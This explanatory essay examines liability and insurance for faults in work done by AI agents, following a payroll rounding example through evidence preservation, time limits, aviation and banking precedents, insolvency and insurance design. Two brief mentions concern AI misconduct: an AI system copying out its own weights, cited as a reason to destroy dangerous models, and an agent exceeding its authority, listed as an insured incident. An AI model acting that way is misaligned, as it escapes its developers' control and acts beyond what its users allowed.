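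Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Keeping them preserves the evidence but doesn't give a client or a court access to it. Anthropic still offers one retired model, Claude Opus 3, through its programming interface on request, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit the company to doing the same for others.

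OpenAI's retirement policy does not commit the company to keeping a model's weights, though some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A provider that builds its agent on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can avoid losing access by saving a copy.

Even with the old model, an expert probably couldn't reproduce the original run exactly, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Developers could once reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. A replay therefore shows how often the model makes a mistake, but it can't show what happened in the original run. A replay also requires the provider's standing instructions and the tools the agent used, so these must be saved along with the model.

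The client can prove that the code rounds up by running it. The provider is more likely to need the replay, either to blame the client's wording or to recover its loss from the model developer. It is also the side that knows which model it used and receives the retirement notice. It would therefore be unfair to end a client's claim early because a model had been retired.

### The cost of keeping everything

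Storing the logs is cheap. If the log of each payroll job took up 100 megabytes, keeping the logs of 3,000 jobs, or fifteen years of sales, would cost about $6 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Protecting them is harder, because they may include the names, hours and pay of each client's workers, and a single break-in would expose the records of thousands of firms.

EU data protection law limits how long a firm may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. Data needed for legal claims is an exception, but a provider would struggle to justify keeping every worker's wage records for fifteen years in case one client in a thousand sues.

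*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls which tools an agent may use and logs its decisions. Once a log entry passes its retention date, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so an auditor can still check that nobody has removed or reordered entries. These records are enough to prove that an agent took an action on a given day, but a court deciding whether the client asked for rounding needs the words of the request, which the system has erased.

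The provider can solve most of this by separating the records at the start. If the tests use invented workers, the specification, instructions, delivered code, model name and test results can contain little or no personal data, so the provider can keep them for years. It can delete the real payslips after a few months.

Preserving models has a more serious drawback. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. A developer might then have good reason to destroy a model that a court would later want to test.

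### Who should lose when the records are gone

Zhao proposes that an auditor call a claim "undecidable" when a necessary record is missing, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A court still has to rule for one side. Normally the side that has to prove a point loses if it can't, and that is usually the client. A provider that deletes its logs after six months can therefore improve its chances in later disputes.

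American federal courts can penalise a party for losing electronic records only if it should have expected a lawsuit when it lost them. They can tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. The payroll provider would therefore face no penalty for routine deletion in month 6, before anyone knew of the rounding.

The opposite rule is that the provider loses the case if it can't produce its records. Verifiable agent insurance works this way, and the EU's product liability directive similarly presumes a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as a court requires. Providers can object that a client could wait until the records were gone and then sue, and that a provider might have deleted them to comply with privacy law. These are good objections to an unlimited rule, but they are much weaker if the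 provider has to keep only the job's instructions, log and model name, with personal data removed, and only for as long as the client can still sue.

The fairest rule is for missing records to count against the side that controlled them. If the payroll provider deleted its log while the client could still sue, the court should presume that nobody asked for the rounding, and let the provider prove otherwise from emails or the specification. If the client kept no history of its own changes, it should have to prove that the line was there at delivery. Workers who lost wages would have controlled none of these records, so a gap should never count against them.

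The provider could prevent the gap in evidence by storing the log for a few dollars a month, so the argument that old claims can't be decided fairly would lose most of its force. Or it could give the log to the client at delivery, with both sides keeping the root hash, and the client would then be responsible for storing the log.

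## Whether longer liability makes anyone more careful

Good records let a court decide an old claim fairly, but they don't show that allowing the claim does any good. Supporters of longer liability say it also prevents harm, because a provider saves nothing by preventing losses it will never have to pay for.

The curve fitted earlier to the times when faults surface gives a rough idea of how much a deadline weakens a provider's incentive to be careful. Suppose one payroll job in twenty has a fault that costs $5,000 a week until someone notices it, and the client then sues at once. Only 9% of faults surface after the first year, but they cause about 41% of the total loss because they run for so long.

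| Liability ends after | Share of faults the provider pays for | Share of losses the provider pays for | Expected payout per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 59% | $3,300 |
| 2 years | 97.5% | 81% | $4,600 |
| 4 years | 99.5% | 94% | $5,300 |
| Never | 100% | 100% | $5,600 |

If a $4,000 test would catch these faults, the provider would skip it under a one-year deadline but run it under a two-year one. Extending liability from four years to forever adds less than $400 to the incentive. The true gain is probably larger because the curve misses some late faults. It is probably much larger for security flaws, which often stay hidden for more than four years.

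These sums assume that the provider can still pay and cares as much about a distant loss as a near one. A young company that pays 30% a year for capital would value a dollar due in fifteen years at about two cents today.

### The client's share of the risk

Supporters of an early deadline reply that long cover makes the client less careful, because people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

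Suppose the provider and the client can each take a precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents $1,500 of expected loss. If one of them bears all losses, only that party takes its precaution. If they split losses equally, each would spend $1,000 to save itself $750, so neither takes its precaution.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) gives a general model of how sharing a loss affects care. The maker of a product pays a share *s* of any loss *L*, and the user bears the rest. Each side adds care until a little more would cost as much as it saves that side. The maker saves *s* × *L* times the drop in the chance of an accident, and the user saves (1 − *s*) × *L* times the drop. Both sides take the right amount of care only if each faces the whole of *L*, which no value of *s* can achieve.

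How much this matters depends on how much users control the risk and how strongly they respond to losing their cover. The best evidence comes from small aircraft.

### Eighteen years for small aircraft

General aviation is civil flying outside the airlines, such as private flights, flying lessons and trips on company jets. Its aircraft last for decades, and until 1994 federal law set no limit on how long their makers stayed liable.

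*Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) collects what the aircraft industry told Congress. Cessna stopped building piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and its chief executive called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the sole reason. For the next eight years it still spent almost $25 million a year defending suits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old aircraft. Piper went bankrupt in 1991. Beech studied 203 crashes and reported that federal investigators had blamed none on design or manufacturing, yet it had spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

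Trial lawyers and consumer groups blamed the slump on recessions, a luxury tax, a glut of aircraft from the 1970s and manufacturers' preference for making business jets. They predicted more deaths if manufacturers no longer feared lawsuits. Pilots, who were giving up their own right to sue, backed the manufacturers. Their main association put support at 92%.

U.S. Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (1994) bars suits against the maker over an accident that happens more than eighteen years after the aircraft's first delivery. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying a scheduled service. The bar does not apply in four situations:

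- The maker knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, or withheld required information from it, and this relates to the cause of the harm.
- The victim was a passenger travelling for emergency treatment.
- The victim was not aboard.
- The maker gave a written warranty that lasts longer.

A replacement or added part gets its own eighteen years, but only for accidents the part allegedly caused. If a mechanic fits a new fuel pump in year 17, the pump's maker stays liable for it until year 35, while liability for the rest of the aircraft still ends in year 18. The EU's product liability directive appears to have no such rule.

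Courts have enforced the concealment exception. In 1989, Bell Helicopter got the FAA's approval to lengthen a maintenance interval for part of a tail rotor without mentioning at least five military crashes that investigators had attributed to the same part. The part failed on a 22-year-old civilian helicopter in 1998 and four people died. A California appeals court refused to throw out the claim.

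The Beech V-tail Bonanza, whose tail sometimes broke up in flight, gave critics an example that was harder to answer. Beech took more than 25 years to acknowledge the defect, longer than the Act's limit. Rodriguez thinks the concealment exception would probably have covered it, but the exception doesn't help victims of a defect that the maker honestly failed to find.

### When owners lost the right to sue

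A change in liability normally affects both sides at once, so a fall in accidents can't show which side became more careful. The Act avoids this problem because owners lose the right to sue as soon as an aircraft turns 18, long after its maker has settled the design and when the maker can change little. Owners of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft of the same model therefore have different rights even though the design is the same.

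Helland and Tabarrok matched the federal aircraft register to accident records from 1982 to 2003 and analysed a sample of 20,000 aircraft. About 0.74% had an accident in a given year. After allowing for age, model, year of manufacture and calendar year, they found that the Act cut this chance by about 11%. The version they published in 2012 estimated a 13.6% reduction, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

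The result held up in several checks in the 2008 paper. Aircraft that turned 18 after the Act passed showed almost the same fall. When the researchers pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. A direct comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, but that estimate was not precise enough to rule out chance.

Owners changed their behaviour too. They retired some old aircraft, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. To study other precautions, the researchers looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, because these should involve careful and careless pilots in roughly their usual proportions. In these accidents, aircraft without cover were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their crews were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

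The whole fall in accidents came from minor ones, which make up only 12% of the total, and this weakens the finding. If the figures are right, nearly all minor accidents disappeared, a drop that Helland and Tabarrok themselves think is too large. They found no fall in serious crashes, perhaps because pilots already have strong reasons to avoid them. Owners who can't sue may also have less reason to report a small accident. Some of the fall came from people flying less, and the study doesn't measure what they lost by it.

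### What the makers did

The study can't show whether makers become careless when their liability has an end date, because they had designed the aircraft it covers long before the Act set one. Most makers had expected to stay liable indefinitely, and the Act then shifted the risk to owners. Helland and Tabarrok suggest that both sides may therefore have had close to the right incentives. A legislature can produce that result only by surprise, since makers of later aircraft know about the limit when they design them. Aircraft built after the Act did not reach the 18-year limit until 2012, nine years after the study's data end.

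An eighteen-year limit probably changes a maker's design choices very little, because at a discount rate of 10%, a dollar payable in year 18 is worth 18 cents when the product is designed. A software provider with a twelve-month limit escapes losses that would come much sooner and so be discounted less.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft makers' liability had made flying more dangerous. Makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Pilots kept flying old aircraft or bought home-built ones, which crash more often, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

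That estimate depends on how much of the slump was due to liability. In GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review by Congress's auditors, aviation experts also blamed recessions, the cost of flying and changing lifestyles. Sales recovered after the Act, from 928 aircraft in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, but the average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. If liability had been adding as much as $100,000 to the price of each aircraft, as the industry claimed, buyers might have expected prices to fall.

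Long liability can also discourage improvements. According to AOPA's *Looking back, looking forward*, an article from the pilots' association that had backed the Act, makers feared that adding a safety feature to new aircraft would help people sue over older ones without it. An agent provider could likewise fear that a new test would help people sue over faults it exposes in last year's code. The article also reports that makers' insurance costs barely fell after the Act but became more predictable, and that some of the burden moved to maintenance firms.

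### Bankers' bonuses

Bankers can also collect their pay long before their mistakes are discovered. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold back part of senior employees' bonuses for several years (deferral) and to take back bonuses already paid if serious problems emerged (clawback). *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) gives minimum periods of three years for deferral and seven for clawback.

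Forcing banks to delay bonuses longer can make bankers less careful. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) models a banker who brings in deals, which the bank sees at once, and checks them for risk, which shows only over time. If the bank pays an up-front bonus just for bringing in deals, a rule that delays the bonus leads the bank to make it depend on how the deals turn out, so the banker checks them more carefully. But if the whole bonus already depends on results, the rule only makes the banker wait longer for it. The bank must then pay more to get the same care, so it may accept less care.

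In the final version of their theory, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) conclude that moderate deferral reliably improves risk management only if the banker could earn enough elsewhere, and that stringent requirements "unambiguously backfire". These results come from a model, and there is little direct evidence on whether the rules made bankers more careful.

There is better evidence on how long bad decisions take to surface. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, reports in *PS21/25* (2025) that 70% of bad outcomes were discovered within four years of the decision, and less than half within three. Bad banking decisions therefore seem to surface much more slowly than faults in code, most of which appear within months.

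The UK used this analysis to justify a shorter wait for bankers' bonuses. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) explains that the longest deferral fell from eight years to four. The eight years included a period when bankers could not sell shares they had received. Since 16 October 2025, the most senior bankers have also been able to receive part of the deferred money from the first year instead of the third.

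On a £1 million bonus, the bank must now defer £468,000. If it releases the money in equal yearly payments, it still holds only £117,000 after three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes have not yet appeared. The regulators rely on clawback for the rest, and on banks' power to cut other unpaid bonuses and freeze payments during investigations. They also wanted UK banks to compete better for staff.

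A law that imposed long holdbacks on agent providers could backfire in the same way. A client and provider that had already tied part of the fee to results would gain little from a longer wait for payment, and the provider would charge more to accept it.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent has no money to lose, so liability can make its work safer only through the people who choose its model, instructions and tests. Those people can apply a lesson much faster than a builder can. The builder of the Virginia stadium could do little about the empty conduits in its other buildings without opening up the structures. A payroll provider that learns of the rounding error can correct its agent the same day and search all the agent's past jobs for the same fault. If that error causes ten faulty jobs a year, correcting it prevents about $1.1 million in losses a year, assuming the faults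 would have surfaced after the average time.

An agent provider could therefore learn more from a late claim than a builder would. But the provider needs only the information, which a complaint could supply without a lawsuit. In aviation, makers must report safety problems to the FAA, which can order owners to replace a part or ground every aircraft of a model. Nobody collects reports of wrong payslips in that way, and a client that can no longer claim has little reason to tell the provider about an old fault. A deadline would do less damage if a version of the Act's concealment exception removed protection from any provider that found a fault and kept quiet.

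On the fitted curve, about 7% of faults take more than 14 months to surface, and by then the developer may have retired the model that made the mistake, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of what the provider learns will then be useless, such as a way of wording instructions that suited only the old model. But a test with a shift that ends at 5:07 works on any model, and new models can repeat old mistakes, as in the earlier study where all eleven models failed the same task. But the model's developer may learn nothing unless the provider passes the complaint on.

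Evidence about pilots applies less easily to clients. Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is closely regulated and owners have plenty of safety information, so buyers of other products might not become more careful if they lost their cover. The payroll client is fairly close to a pilot because it holds the wage records and can check them every month. It also risks only money, and in the aircraft data the accidents that fell were the minor ones. A client with a hidden security hole or wrong advice about overtime can't make a similar check, so losing its cover would not make it more careful.

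A court or a contract can give both sides a reason to take care by reducing the client's damages for losses that a reasonable check would have prevented. If an ordinary reconciliation would have exposed the rounding in month 3, the provider would pay for the first 13 weeks, or $65,000, and the client would bear the other $235,000. If one job in twenty is faulty, the provider would still expect to pay an average of $3,250 per job, which is more than the $2,000 cost of the test. If no reasonable check would have found the fault, the provider would pay for the full loss.

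## Who can still pay years later

A client can win its claim and still collect nothing. If the payroll provider owes $300,000 but has closed, a longer time limit doesn't help the client. Later claims are more likely to go unpaid because the firm has had longer to fail and its owners have had longer to take out the profits. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, people can sue a company for three years after it dissolves, but by then it has usually paid its money out to creditors and shareholders.

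### A firm with $50,000

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that this also makes harm more likely, because a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, which are all it can lose.

Suppose a small provider has $50,000 in assets. If one job in twenty is faulty, the expected harm is still $15,000 a job, but the provider expects to lose only 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. It would pay for a $2,000 test that catches the fault but not a $4,000 one, although either would be well worth its cost.

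The incentive gets weaker as the firm sells more, because it can lose its $50,000 only once. If it sells 20 untested jobs, there is a 64% chance that at least one is faulty, so it expects to lose $32,000. Testing all 20 would cost $40,000, so the firm does better by testing none, which leaves its clients with an expected loss of $300,000.

Shavell found that the problem is milder when a firm pays only for harm caused by careless work. Suppose the $2,000 test catches half the faults. In a contract claim, where the provider pays however careful it was, the test cuts its expected loss on one job from $2,500 to $1,250. That saves less than the test costs, so the provider skips it. In a negligence claim, a provider that ran the test might owe nothing, so the test would save it the full $2,500, which is more than its price.

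A firm like this also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for $300,000 of cover would be $15,000 a job, and five-sixths of that would go toward losses the firm could not have paid itself. In Shavell's model, firms whose assets fall below a certain level buy no cover even if they dislike risk. Providers with the fewest assets to pay a late claim are therefore the least likely to be insured.

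### Insurance that stops with the premiums

Errors and omissions insurance, called professional indemnity in Britain, pays when a client loses money because of the insured firm's faulty work. It is the policy most likely to cover the payroll loss, and insurers usually sell it on a claims-made basis. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* explains that a claims-made policy pays only for claims that arrive while it is in force, whereas an occurrence policy pays for harm that happened while it was in force, whenever the claim arrives.

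A claims-made policy may also exclude claims over work done before a set date, called the retroactive date. A firm that closes or changes owners can buy an extended reporting period, also called tail or runoff cover, which gives clients longer to claim over work done before the policy ended.

Suppose the payroll provider has a claims-made policy on the day it delivers the code, and lets it lapse in month 13. The accountant finds the fault a month later. The client has already overpaid about $280,000 by the time the policy ends, but nobody has claimed, so the insurer owes nothing. The result depends entirely on what the provider did about its insurance in the meantime:

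| What the provider did | What the insurer pays in month 14 |
|---|---|
| Kept renewing the same policy | The claim, up to the policy's limit |
| Let the policy lapse in month 13 | Nothing |
| Let it lapse but bought a one-year extended reporting period | The claim, up to the limit |
| Switched insurers in month 13, with a retroactive date of that day | Nothing, because the work is older than the new policy |
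| Had an occurrence policy that covered financial loss, and let it lapse | About $280,000, for the harm before month 13 |

The case in the last row is mostly theoretical. Occurrence cover is common in general liability insurance, which pays for injury, property damage and a few other harms, but rarely for a wage bill that is too high.

Some claims-made policies include a free reporting window of 30 or 60 days, which might be just long enough to help the payroll client. Insurers commonly refuse this window to firms that stopped paying their premiums. Several years of extra reporting time often cost more than a full year's premium, and the firm has to pay for it while closing, with no income. The firm also has little reason to pay, because the extension mostly protects its former clients.

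A one-year extension may not be enough. If a provider closed the day after its last payroll job, the extension would cover only about 59% of that job's likely losses, based on the earlier estimate.

A client can require the provider to keep its insurance for three years after delivery. That helps while the provider is in business, since the client can ask for proof of renewal each year. If the provider closes and lets the insurance lapse, the client can claim for the broken promise, but the company will have no money to pay.

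### What insurers exclude in 2026

Insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Its definition of generative AI includes models that can create code, as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association of American insurance agents.

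Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's account of each AI exclusion. The most important for late harm is CG 35 08, which removes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from "products/completed operations" cover, the part of a general liability policy that pays for harm after a firm has sold its product or finished its work. If an agent-written heating app burned down a house years after its launch, a provider with this exclusion would have to pay for the house out of its own funds.

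The three forms would make no difference to the payroll client, because general liability insurance doesn't cover its kind of loss anyway. A different exclusion, from the insurer Berkley, is a bigger threat to such clients because it is meant for errors and omissions policies, among others. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to Lloyd's of London insurers, sets out a similar "absolute exclusion". It rules out claims arising from anyone's use of AI, and specifically from any service the insured firm performs that incorporates AI. An agent provider whose policy had this wording would have almost no cover.

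Few people know how many policies contain these exclusions. Verisk's Joe Lam told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the company's forms. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises an analysis of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed with state regulators between 1 January and 21 April. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings on generative AI, and regulators rejected fewer than 1%. But insurers often file a form to keep the option open and then use it only for some customers. The analysis counted 5,498 exclusions of all kinds for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once other cover runs out, and only 342 for professional liability. Professional liability policies, which agent providers need most, may therefore have changed less so far.

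Claims-made cover makes a new exclusion effectively retroactive. Suppose the payroll provider's policy does not mention AI when it delivers the code, and the insurer adds an absolute AI exclusion at renewal in month 12. If the claim arrives in month 14, the new wording applies, so the insurer can refuse to pay for work that the old policy would have covered. Under an occurrence policy, the insurer could not take back cover for harm that had already happened.

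### What the new AI policies cover

The law firm Fenwick compares these exclusions with how insurers treated cyber risk. Older policies often covered cyber risk by default, then insurers excluded it and specialists began selling separate policies. AI cover is following the same pattern, and several new policies are on sale or due soon.

The closest match to the payroll case is a policy from Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* lists third parties' financial losses from a model's errors or inaccurate outputs. In January 2026 Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million. Testudo, which sells insurance on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $9.25 million for each insured firm, according to Atrium, one of those insurers. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, lists injury, property damage and advertising injury (harms such as libel or copyright infringement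 in advertising), so its policy seems designed to replace the cover that the Verisk forms remove.

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. It covers an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority or producing inaccurate output. The insurer may pay to correct the output and replace money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. A payroll client might persuade Cowbell to pay for repairing the code, but the client would have more trouble recovering the wages because it approved every pay run.

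The insurers advertise what triggers a payment and how much they will pay, but say much less about late claims. Cowbell's announcement doesn't mention a reporting period. Big "I" describes Testudo's policy as claims-made, so a client with a late claim depends on the provider having renewed the policy or bought an extension.

The limits are also small compared with the losses from a fault that affects many clients. If the rounding error cost 200 clients $300,000 each, or $60 million in total, a $9.25 million policy would pay 30 of them in full and a $25 million policy would pay 83.

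### Cover that a builder cannot cancel

France solved the problem of lapsed insurance for building work in 1978. Under the Spinetta law, a builder is liable for ten years after the owner accepts the work if serious damage threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for use. The builder must insure this liability before work starts, and the policy in force then covers the job for the whole ten years without further premiums. If the builder goes bankrupt in year two, the owner can still claim from its insurer in year eight.

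The owner must buy a second policy, which pays for repairs before anyone has settled who was at fault. The owner's insurer normally has 60 days to say whether the policy covers the damage, and after paying, it recovers the money from the builder's insurer. Larger and riskier buildings also need an independent inspector during construction.

Under a policy like this, the client would still have had cover in month 14 even if the payroll provider had stopped paying premiums in month 13. But the client also depends on the insurer staying solvent. CBL Insurance Europe, an Irish insurer that had sold ten-year cover in France, collapsed in 2018 while it still owed years of cover.

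If agents' work were as faulty as in the payroll example, with one faulty job in twenty, an insurer would need a premium of $15,000 a job to break even on ten years of cover. That is more than a third of the $40,000 price. If a $2,000 test caught 90% of the faults, the break-even premium would fall to $1,500, and the test and premium together would cost $3,500, or about 9% of the price.

The provider would run that test only if the insurer could see whether it had. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance makes people more careful when insurers can observe their care and usually less careful when they can't. For the small provider with $50,000, the test saves $2,250 a job without insurance, $13,500 with full cover and a premium that depends on testing, and nothing with full cover at a flat premium.

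Insurers can check an agent more easily than they can check a building site. They can give it 50 sample payroll jobs before setting the premium and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the underlying model. Hopkins suggests questions for insurance application forms about who checks the AI's output, that person's qualifications and staff training. These are a much weaker check, because the applicant can answer them all without anyone testing the agent's work.

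### Bonds, parent companies and funds

Hua and colleagues list the performance bond as construction's standard protection against a contractor that fails to deliver. The surety, the firm that issues the bond, tries to recover any payment from the contractor, so it mainly checks whether the contractor is solvent and has finished similar jobs. American bonds often cover the full contract price and British ones about 10%, and both normally end at completion or within a year or two. A two-year American-style bond would have paid the payroll client even if the provider was bankrupt, but at most $40,000.

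A claimant can also pursue other companies in the same group. Property developers often set up a separate company for each building and close it after selling the flats. The UK's Building Safety Act 2022 lets the High Court make a building liability order, which makes a company liable for an associated company's building defects if the court considers that just and equitable, even if the associated company no longer exists. Companies count as associated if one controlled the other, or a third controlled both, at any time since the work began, so a parent can't escape liability by selling the subsidiary. In 2024 the court made the first such order, against the parent of a developer that was in liquidation.

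A similar rule for agents would stop a large firm from selling risky work through a subsidiary with no money. It would not reach an independent start-up, which has no parent and whose investors usually own too little to control it.

Under the European Union's product liability directive, several firms can each be liable for the whole of the same damage, so an injured person may be able to choose a defendant that can still pay. If the maker of a heating app has gone out of business, an injured family might still recover everything from the developer of a defective model inside the app. When the maker is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, or in some cases the maker's representative or the warehouse firm that ships the product.

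If every liable firm is insolvent or gone, the directive allows but doesn't require member states to pay injured people from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money. The family whose house burned down could benefit from such a scheme if its country had one, but the payroll client couldn't because it is a company.

Shavell gives an older example of the same idea, the funds in some American states that pay victims of drivers who are uninsured and can't pay. In New Jersey, motor insurers contribute to the fund. In the UK, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers of failed financial firms up to a fixed cap, using levies on firms still in business. It already covers some of the late pension claims described earlier. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers no-fault schemes for harm from AI agents more generally, which would pay victims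 quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme would suit someone who lost a pension through a chatbot's advice and can't show how the mistake arose. But it would give providers no reason to prevent such mistakes unless it charged careless ones more.

The payroll client could also insure itself. Shavell points out that, in principle, victims would not go uncompensated if they understood their risks and bought insurance. A client's own policy lasts as long as the client keeps paying the premiums, whatever happens to the provider.

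| Device | Cost | Who checks the provider | If 200 clients share one $300,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-made policy with an extension | A yearly premium, then a lump sum on closing | The insurer, at each renewal | It pays up to its limit, perhaps $9 million to $25 million of the $60 million. |
| Prepaid ten-year cover | One premium for each job | The insurer, before the work starts | The insurer owes all $60 million unless it has set a cap. |
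| Performance bond | A small percentage of the price | The surety, which looks mostly at finances | The bonds pay at most $8 million if each equals the price. |
| Order against an associated company | Nothing in advance, but a court case later | The parent company | It depends on what the group owns. |
| Compensation fund | A levy on every provider | Nobody, unless the levy depends on risk | The whole industry pays, and can spread the cost over years. |
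| The client's own insurance | A premium that the client pays | The client, or its insurer | Each client has its own limit, but one insurer may cover many of them. |

None of these options fully handles correlated claims. A fund comes closest because it can borrow and let providers repay over time. If 1,000 providers shared the $60 million equally, each would owe $60,000. Paying that at once would bankrupt the firm with $50,000, but over ten years it would owe $6,000 a year. Careful providers would reasonably object to paying for a rival's mistake.

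Prepaid insurance is the best fit for ordinary faults that are unrelated to one another. It can still pay after the provider is gone, and the insurer has a reason to test the agent because its own money is at stake. An escrowed reserve can also pay after the provider is gone, but no more than the provider put in.

### Whether compulsory cover would shut out small providers

Most providers will not buy ten years of insurance unless a law or a client requires it. The main objection to a law is that it would keep small firms out of the market. A new provider with no claims history may face a high premium or find no insurer, while a large competitor can pay its own losses or negotiate a discount.

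Shavell's 2005 paper supports part of this objection. Some people would gain more from an activity than the harm they would be expected to cause, but can't afford the premium in advance. A law requiring insurance for the whole possible loss would exclude them, so the best requirement may be lower. The small provider has only $50,000, so it can't pay $30,000 in advance to insure 20 jobs at the tested rate and also spend $40,000 on tests.

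The firm could afford the premium if it were due when the client paid for each job. It would receive $40,000, spend $2,000 on the test, pay the insurer $1,500 and keep the rest. Prepaid cover for each job is therefore easier for small firms to afford than a large annual policy. A minimum-asset rule would be much harsher, because requiring $300,000 in the bank would shut out this firm however well it tested its work.

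The law is also meant to exclude some providers. A provider that won't test must pay $15,000 a job for cover, a cost its clients bore without knowing it before the law. If clients won't pay enough to meet that cost, the provider's work is probably worth less to them than it costs.

Insurers might also refuse to cover agents at any price, which is a harder problem. If a law required cover while insurers kept adding absolute exclusions, insurers would decide who could sell agents' work. In France, a builder refused by an insurer can go to a public body, the Bureau central de tarification, which sets a premium at which that insurer must cover the builder. This works because insurers have decades of data on building defects. Nobody has ten years of data on agents' faults, so an official premium would be largely a guess, and insurers might leave the market if it was too low.

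A government could start by requiring cover that insurers can price, such as $100,000 for three years on each job above a certain size. That would pay only a third of the payroll client's $300,000 loss, but it is twice what the small provider has in the bank.

The EU directive protects small software firms by letting a manufacturer that builds a small firm's component into its product agree by contract not to recover its losses from that firm. The larger company pays the injured person. It is more likely to be in business ten years later and can test the component before using it. An independent agent provider that sells directly to clients has no such company behind it, so a prepaid policy may be the only source of money left for its clients.
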